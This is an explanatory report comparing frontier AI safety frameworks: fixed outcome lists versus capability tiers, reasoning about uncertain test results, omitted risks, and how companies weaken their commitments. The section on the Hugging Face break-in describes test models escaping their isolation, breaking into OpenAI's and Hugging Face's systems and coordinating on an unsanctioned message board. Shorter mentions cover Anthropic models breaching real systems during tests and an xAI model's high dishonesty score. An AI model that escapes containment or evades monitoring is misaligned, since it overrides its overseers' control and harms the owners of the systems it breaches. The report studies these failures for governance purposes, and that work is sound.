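| Fixed list, for models that contribute to the scenario | Depends on how sure the developer must be | Depends on how sure the developer must be | 0 to 20 | 160 to 800 |
| Fixed list, with safeguards for every model | Safeguards | Safeguards | 0 | 800 |

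Moving from the tier rule to the rule-out standard protects 20 more dangerous models and burdens 640 more safe ones, or 32 safe models for each dangerous one. The change is worthwhile if leaving a dangerous model unprotected is more than 32 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards to a safe one. It almost certainly is worthwhile when the safeguard is a filter that inconveniences some biologists and the model might help start a pandemic. People could reasonably disagree when the safeguard keeps the model off the market for a year.

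More evidence can reduce the number of models that need safeguards under the rule-out standard. Suppose the developer runs a second test, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, on the 660 models that the first test cleared. It clears 514 of them, of which only two, or about 0.4%, are dangerous, so those 514 models can go without the safeguards. But the calculation fails if both tests miss the same kind of dangerous model. For example, two sets of written questions might both miss a model that is bad at exams but good at guiding someone through laboratory work. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous stays at 3%.

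The starting estimate also matters. If the developer had put the chance of a crossing at 7%, one negative result would have lowered it to below 1%. If the developer had started at 50%, the same result would have left it at 11%. A negative result from an equally accurate test may therefore be reassuring for last year's model but not for this year's. Nobody knows the 20%, the 90% or the 80% exactly, either. To measure how many crossings a test catches, researchers would need models they already knew were dangerous.

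### Where a fixed list puts the doubt

A developer with a fixed list doesn't have to estimate how many people would attempt a biological attack, but it still has to decide whether its model would help them enough to matter or, in Meta's terms, whether the model could "substantially contribute".

That judgement relies on the same evidence as a capability threshold. Active Site's results would leave Meta as unsure whether a model substantially contributes as they left Anthropic unsure whether a model significantly helps. A list that requires safeguards only when a model probably contributes works like the tier rule in the example, while one that requires them for even a remote possibility works like the rule-out standard. A list with a single question is therefore no better at handling doubt than a graded scale, unless it also specifies who has to prove what.

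A fixed list avoids this problem if its safeguards apply to every model, because the developer then needs no test to decide whether to use them. But the safeguards can also interrupt ordinary users. Anthropic's Fable models give an idea of how often, although Anthropic restricts them because of their capabilities, not a universal rule. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the first version's safeguards interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests, or about two a day for someone who makes 40.

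The safeguards affect biologists more. Anthropic has since made them more precise, and Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. It still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic reduces the effect by passing blocked biology requests to a less restricted model, Opus 5, and by letting organisations apply for access to Mythos. If the same safeguards covered every model, Anthropic would have no less restricted model to pass these requests to.

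A developer that gives every model safeguards must also decide how strong to make them. A filter that stops a curious student may not stop a well-funded team, so the developer still needs to know whether its model could help such a team. It could rely less on tests by giving every capable model the safeguards that cause little disruption, such as monitoring for misuse and basic protection of the weights. Doubtful test results would then matter only for more disruptive measures, such as blocking most biology research requests or delaying a release.

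## Dangers that a list or a tier system leaves out

A developer can test a model only for dangers that somebody has thought of. It may carefully measure how much the model helps with biological weapons and still miss a danger that nobody foresaw, or one that it considered and left out. At Three Mile Island, engineers had prepared for a far larger leak than the one that led to the meltdown.

### The tests a danger has to pass

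OpenAI and Meta each publish a set of criteria, and a danger must meet every one for the company's framework to cover it. The two sets are almost identical because OpenAI drew partly on the set Meta had published two months earlier.

| Criterion | What the company looks for | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A chain of causes leading from the model to the harm | Dangers that nobody can yet describe |
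| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Tests of ability that closely track the harm | Dangers that are hard to study |
| Severe (OpenAI) or catastrophic (Meta) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at OpenAI; large-scale, devastating effects at Meta | Smaller harms, however common |
| Net new | A harm that people could not cause with existing tools at the same scale or cost | Harms that AI barely changes |
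| Instantaneous or irremediable | Damage that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Gradual harms that society has time to correct |

The severity test can exclude a lot of damage because the companies apply it to one danger at a time. If 30 kinds of harm each cost $20 billion, they would cost $600 billion in total, but none would meet OpenAI's standard on its own.

It is also unclear what counts as gradual. If AI-assisted fraud cost $2 billion a week, the losses would reach $200 billion in about two years. Banks and police could respond in that time, so a strict reader might exclude fraud. Meta nevertheless lists large-scale fraud and scams among its catastrophic outcomes, while OpenAI has no category for them.

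OpenAI requires a danger to be measurable because a threshold that nobody can measure cannot trigger a safeguard. Meta has no separate test for measurability, but it has a similar requirement: it counts a danger as plausible only if it can define a threat scenario to simulate. Both companies therefore tend to exclude the dangers that people understand least, even though not knowing the odds is one of the main arguments for precaution.

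Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms will not meet its criteria because they unfold gradually or people can partly repair them. It leaves those to its other safety processes. It also concedes that it may not have anticipated every threat scenario.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped or moved

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion, meaning the use of models to change people's beliefs. It graded persuasion from low to critical, as it did other dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI now handles persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, publishing rules for how its models should behave, and investigating influence operations.

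A successful influence campaign could in principle help start a war, which would easily be severe enough. But the harm would depend on many people's decisions, and it would be hard to show how much the model had contributed.

In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group of "research categories", which are dangers it studies but does not yet grade. It said this was because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also noted that a weapon-maker would need fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI still tries to stop its models from helping with such weapons.

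OpenAI also split up its old category of model autonomy. AI self-improvement kept its own thresholds. Long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and a model's ability to copy itself and survive became research categories. OpenAI considered its threat models for these two abilities too immature for closer tracking.

Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy in February 2026, along with references to cyber operations, and gave no explanation. The same revision added a new danger, sabotage by AI models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that cyber operations had never been a formal category, only an ability under "active assessment". They suggest that Anthropic may have come to see the removed risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That view would be hard to reconcile with its advice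 to governments four months later, which named offensive cyber operations as one of four dangers that developers should have to test for.

### How manipulation came back

Signatories of the EU's code of practice must assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore brought back much of its old persuasion category under that name in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators.

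The code made OpenAI name manipulation as a danger, but the new category is much less developed than the others and has no threshold. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of the other three dangers but is still working out how to assess this one.

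Other developers have made more progress. Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation, and Shanghai AI Laboratory placed models in its green and yellow zones for persuasion in 2025. The difficulty of measuring manipulation is therefore a weak reason to leave it out altogether.

### Could an incomplete list be fatal?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of dangers will be incomplete "in potentially fatal ways", even if missing dangers are added one at a time. They wrote for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own.

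Collman and colleagues expect the most capable models to behave in ways no expert could have predicted, so a developer that asks experts to imagine disasters and then looks for early signs of each one could miss some dangers. They also argue that a small gap in safeguards matters much more when a system is good at finding gaps. If accidents happened at random along 100 equally likely routes, a developer that guarded 99 of them would prevent about 99% of accidents, but a model that keeps looking for a way around its restrictions may find the one unguarded route every time.

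Collman and colleagues want companies to assume that they have missed something important. They argue that a company should estimate the total risk, including the part it cannot describe, and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They criticize Anthropic's March 2025 policy for leaving out highly persuasive models on the grounds that the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. They would have accepted the omission if an estimate had shown that the risk was very low.

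A risk that nobody can describe is difficult to estimate, but past incidents provide a starting point. Collman and colleagues note that the oil industry distinguishes dangers that a company has formally recorded from those it has not, and investigates accidents and near misses partly to find and record the missing ones. Suppose that three of a developer's last ten serious incidents came from causes missing from its list. If the same proportion held for catastrophes, a 0.7% risk from the listed dangers would imply a total risk of about 1%. The assumption that catastrophes resemble smaller incidents is weak, especially when a new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

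Taken to its conclusion, the argument counts against every framework, because no developer can show that the dangers it has missed are small. Collman and colleagues would probably accept this, since they think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence at the current level of understanding. Less pessimistic people can still agree that a framework should allow for omissions. The review covers five frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025, so it does not include OpenAI's research categories or Meta's later list.

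### Risks that no framework owns

Other dangers are easy to foresee but fall outside the companies' frameworks. Maynard (2026) calls these "orphan risks" in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identifies four filters that affect whether a risk stays in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

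OpenAI kept working on persuasion after it removed the category. But Maynard points out that this work had no published thresholds or promised responses, and that there was no public record of how the company's thinking changed. Maynard also finds little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely before OpenAI named it again in 2026, but by then regulators had begun to influence the list.

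The evidence for the first two filters is strong, because OpenAI openly requires dangers to be measurable and severe. It is harder to establish from published documents that competitive cost plays a role, since a company is unlikely to give it as a reason for dropping a danger.

Maynard proposes treating risk as a threat to anything people value, which would cover many of the dangers that lists leave out. It would also make the list very long, and companies have reasonable arguments for a short one. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that it handles many lesser harms in other ways. Setting a threshold for every kind of harm would leave its staff less time for each.

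Other policies may also suit some dangers better. An influence campaign needs accounts, money and an audience, which testing a model before release cannot detect. OpenAI therefore argues that monitoring how people use a model is more effective against manipulation. But monitoring does little once a model's weights are public, because people can then run the model where the company cannot see how they use it.

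Finally, companies can search for dangers they have missed. In 2023, OpenAI planned a dedicated workstream to find "unknown unknowns". Meta runs periodic workshops where experts propose new outcomes and scenarios, and it also draws on user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. The EU's code also requires companies to search for further risks. Companies do add entries to their lists, as Meta did with loss of control in April 2026. But a search is not enough unless the company acts on what it finds. OpenAI had named long-range autonomy as a research category 15 months before its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

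### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

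OpenAI had foreseen something very similar. In the cyber section of its 2025 framework, it warned that models able to act alone for long periods and get past isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

OpenAI required protection against misbehaviour by models rated High in cybersecurity before their large-scale internal use, but it was unclear whether this rule covered a model during a test. The company's framework dealt mainly with models it planned to release and with major new agents, including those for internal use. OpenAI could decide for itself when to assess a model still in development. Its monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on internal use and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every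 run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI and its critics had already disagreed about when the rule applied. In February, according to Fortune (2026), safety experts said the company had failed to implement the required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The framework includes that condition in its description of the risk but not beside the safeguard. Fortune notes that the models in the July incident reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the condition.

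OpenAI made long-range autonomy a research category and set no threshold for it, so there was no agreed way to tell whether a model had it.

But a better list might not have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. An oil company is supposed to investigate near misses like these.

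People also disagree about what kind of danger this was. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling it a loss of human control. Khlaaf says the system was working on a task OpenAI had given it, blames faulty reward functions, and says few people understand the limits of isolated test environments. If Khlaaf is right, the incident was mainly an engineering failure. A company that classified it that way might never count it as evidence about loss of control, although better isolation and monitoring would help under either description.

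Meta's fixed list described the problem more directly, but only because Meta had added loss of control to it three months earlier. In one scenario, a model evades monitoring to achieve its objectives, and Meta recognizes that this can happen during internal use. OpenAI's document for regulators had covered loss of control since May, with tiers that were still largely exploratory, and this coverage did not prevent the break-in.

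At least one other company overlooked this danger. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Safeguards that don't depend on a named danger

After the break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. It began monitoring all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of the models involved. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

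By November, OpenAI had disconnected its frontier training systems from the internet and extended monitoring to all internal deployments with tools. In late September, it was still working on a framework to turn its new practices into rules.

A model's general capability and access to tools trigger much of this monitoring, regardless of the model's score in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI can therefore catch some kinds of misbehaviour that it never listed, much as American nuclear operators prepare for a loss of power whatever its cause.

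Tiers are no better than fixed lists at finding unnamed dangers, because a danger outside the named categories has no tier. A fixed list may do slightly better if its outcomes are broad. For example, "loss of the ability to monitor a model" applies even if nobody foresaw how the loss would happen, whereas a capability tier requires somebody to identify the relevant ability first.

Tiers are more useful for deciding how far to extend general safeguards. When OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it began monitoring all use of the model with tools, not only training and tests. This broader monitoring also provided protection against dangers outside cybersecurity.

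General safeguards do much less against manipulation or other harms that build up slowly after release. A message from an influence campaign may look like ordinary writing, and a monitor will not flag it unless somebody has decided what to look for. Who writes the list matters a great deal for these dangers, because a regulator can add one that a company would prefer to leave out.

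## Which kind of commitment is harder to weaken

A company that writes its own framework can rewrite it, and has the most reason to do so when following a rule would hurt its interests. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models every four to six weeks, and both had just filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. Neither a fixed list nor a tier system is enough on its own to bind a company in that position. They differ mainly in how the company can loosen them and how easily outsiders would notice.

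### Ways to loosen a tier or a list

A company with tiers can make a threshold vaguer. One of Google DeepMind's levels used to cover models that substantially accelerated AI progress compared with 2020–2024, with "2x" as an example. In September 2025 the company replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and gave no figure. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind's announcement described its levels as "sharpened".

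A company can also drop a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, from August 2025, did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's limits.

Even when a commitment sets an exact number, a company can dispute which models it covers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, records that xAI promised in its August framework to keep the dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

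Finally, a company can keep its tiers unchanged but decline to declare that a model has crossed one. This way of weakening a commitment is the hardest to spot because the policy's text doesn't change.

A company can weaken a list in similar ways. Suppose it promises to prevent its models from contributing to a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. It could raise the threshold to 1,000 deaths, or limit the scenario to attackers without scientific training. It could also leave the wording unchanged but decide that a model which shortens the attackers' work by a third does not "contribute".

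Meta's first framework could become weaker without Meta doing anything, because a model no longer "uniquely" enabled a threat scenario once a rival had released an equally helpful model. The 2026 wording fixed most of this problem.

The removal of a danger from a short list may be easy to miss unless somebody compares the two versions line by line, although supporters of such lists might expect people to notice. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its policy without giving a reason. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 23 of 31 removed promises. These were promises of every kind, not only entries on a list of dangers.

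### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, published on February 24, removed that language.

Under its old promise, Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could also lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle. They add that Anthropic gave the impression that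 its promise was binding and failed to correct it.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that rivals would not follow. If it stopped while others continued, less careful companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also argued that its tiers had created a bad incentive. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required extremely costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a strong reason not to declare a crossing. Suppose a delay would cost a company $10 billion and the evidence suggests a 60% chance that its model has crossed the threshold. Managers who call the evidence inconclusive save $10 billion without breaking a written rule. If a crossing required only $50 million of extra monitoring, they would have much less reason to call it inconclusive. The employee who led Anthropic's rewrite had felt such pressure,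 but did not think it had led the company to any unreasonable decisions.

Later events give the incentive argument some support. In November 2026, nine months after it dropped the implied pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. But OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though that level could have meant a halt, so a company may declare a tier even when doing so could have serious consequences. OpenAI could limit those consequences, however, by deciding for itself that its safeguards were adequate.

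### GovAI's assessment and the critics

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would also have been a credible warning, while a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would attract far less attention. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the loosening without the added transparency.

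Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the new policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised regular risk reports that also cover some internal models, and published a roadmap of safety goals, though it does not treat those goals as firm commitments. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. Williams and Freund argue that the alternative to dropping the pause was to keep it and use the exception when the time came. Anthropic would then have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

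On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing especially capable models. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. By October the company was circulating its own draft bill, though it allows a suspension only in narrow circumstances.

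*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls Anthropic's old policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made. It treats the revision of that policy as more important than xAI's conduct because the revision "reveals a failure mode that current laws are unable to address". California can punish a company for breaking its framework, but a company can avoid this by changing the framework first.

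Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, since one careless rival was enough to release the company from it. The change mostly removed the embarrassment of having to use that exception in public. That is still a loss, because embarrassment is one of the few penalties for breaking a voluntary promise.

A fixed list would probably have faced the same problem. A developer that must control a catastrophe however unlikely it seems may need equally expensive safeguards, even while the evidence of danger is still weak. Meta, whose framework starts from a list of outcomes, also replaced its instruction to "Stop" with one to continue under safeguards.

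### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies have clauses like Anthropic's old exception. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. When it introduced the clause in April 2025, OpenAI said it would first check that any adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds beyond competitors' models when it decides on a release. The previous version had no such provision.

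These clauses have a sensible purpose. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere without safeguards, one company's strict safeguards inconvenience its customers and may prevent little harm. The Frontier Model Forum has made the related point that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

However, such clauses can allow the least careful company to set the standard for everyone. Suppose ten companies each promise to keep their safeguards as long as the other nine do, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without them. The chance that all ten keep their safeguards for a year is about 35%. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline that the others measure themselves against.

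Companies' recent offers to slow down are also conditional. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide suspension of frontier development, but only if no competitor used it to get ahead. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, dismissed the talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing". In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that their companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that the proposals depend on cooperation and, to some extent, regulation.

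Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Unlike a pause, this does little to weaken a company's position against its rivals.

Amodei thinks the most feasible international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects an agreement on testing models before release to be harder to reach, and a speed limit on self-improving AI systems harder still. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on a short list than on graded tiers, and an agreement would remove Anthropic's main reason for loosening its promise.

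### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

A caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* states that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". It gives no source. The closest match is Zhu's September 2026 study, but its figures of nine and twelve count framework revisions, not companies.

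Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions. In nine pairs, most changes to existing promises weakened those promises. The pairs come from seven companies, with four from xAI. No company outside these seven had published more than one labelled version, so the newspaper's claim about nine companies is almost certainly wrong. The newspaper may have combined METR's count of nine companies with capability thresholds with a separate complaint about moving goalposts.

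Zhu followed each promise from one version to the next and checked whether the company had changed the promise's scope or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Zhu counted a promise as weaker if a change made it stricter in one way and looser in another. An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases. Other AI models largely agreed about which promises had become weaker, but no second person coded the changes independently.

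Of 306 changes to existing promises, 230 (75%) weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document. Leaving out the mixed changes lowers the share to 70%. The 75% figure excludes 173 new promises. If each of those counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. That is probably too low, because new promises can be trivial, but counting them makes the overall trend less clear.

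In their own accounts, the companies also did not make clear 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, and the study did not test whether competition caused the changes.

### What the grades show

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

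The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades cover what a company commits to in its framework, and do not measure whether it keeps those commitments or whether its thresholds are set correctly. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

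For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

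Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. The index's section on frameworks also uses SaferAI's indicators, so the two sets of grades are not fully independent.

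The table compares the five companies that appear in both sets of grades and in Zhu's study. The last column combines each company's traced revisions and leaves out new promises.

| Company | Type of framework | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade for frameworks, 2026 | Changed promises that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tiers, then arguments from February 2026 | 34% | B- | 88% |
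| OpenAI | Tiers | 33% | C+ | 94% |
| Meta | List of outcomes, with tiers | 21% | C- | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels | 20% | C | 58% |
| xAI | Numerical limits on tests | 16% | D | 65% |

Meta's framework is the only one clearly built around outcomes, and it also has tiers, so these figures cannot show that either approach is better. Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind in one set of grades and below it in the other. A 15% for governance, which has little to do with lists or tiers, also lowered Meta's SaferAI score. Without that area, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at about 23%.

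Meta scored highest for describing the outcomes it would not accept (75%) and for modelling how they could come about (41%), both of which a fixed list does well. But it scored only 10% for describing how good its safeguards against misuse had to be. On the promise to halt development if safeguards fall short, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all scored 50%, the highest score any company received on that criterion.

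Meta's low share of weakened promises is some evidence that lists are harder to weaken, but it comes from a single revision with 24 changes. The count also gives equal weight to a small change in reporting and the removal of an instruction to stop. Anthropic's detailed policy earned the best grades and then lost many of its promises, partly because it contained more of them, so a good grade is poor evidence that a commitment will last.

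### What changes when a promise becomes law

Under current law, a list is harder to weaken than a tier system, but only because officials wrote the list, while companies write their own tiers. A developer cannot raise California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries by revising its framework, and a company that signs the EU's code cannot drop any of the code's four dangers. But California's law and the EU's code both let companies choose the thresholds for their tiers, so a company can still loosen them.

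California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. These developers each have revenue of more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so a single fine would be less than a day's revenue. Delaying a major model could cost far more. Several violations, or the bad publicity, might hurt a developer more than a single fine.

Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, depended on whether a condition in one part of OpenAI's framework also applied in another. Fines for broken promises may encourage companies to make vaguer ones. In August 2025, before the law passed, xAI had already changed several promises from "would" to "may", which would make it hard for an official to punish the company for not keeping them.

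Companies must at least explain their revisions. California requires them to justify a material change within 30 days of making it, and the EU code requires them to write a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Neither requires a company to list every promise it has changed. Zhu compared three revisions made before California's law took effect in January 2026 with five made afterwards. The share of changes that companies failed to make clear rose from 60% to 67%, and the share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law caused either difference.

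The US government has acted much more forcefully under other powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The department cited national security, so it did not have to wait for Anthropic to declare that a threshold had been crossed. A company can't easily weaken such a power, but without a published list or threshold, nobody can predict when the government will use it.

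Zhu proposes a milder remedy, making companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the promise. Publishing a marked-up copy would come close to this. Anthropic has done that for five of its seven revisions since version 2.0, but not for version 3.0, which dropped the pause.
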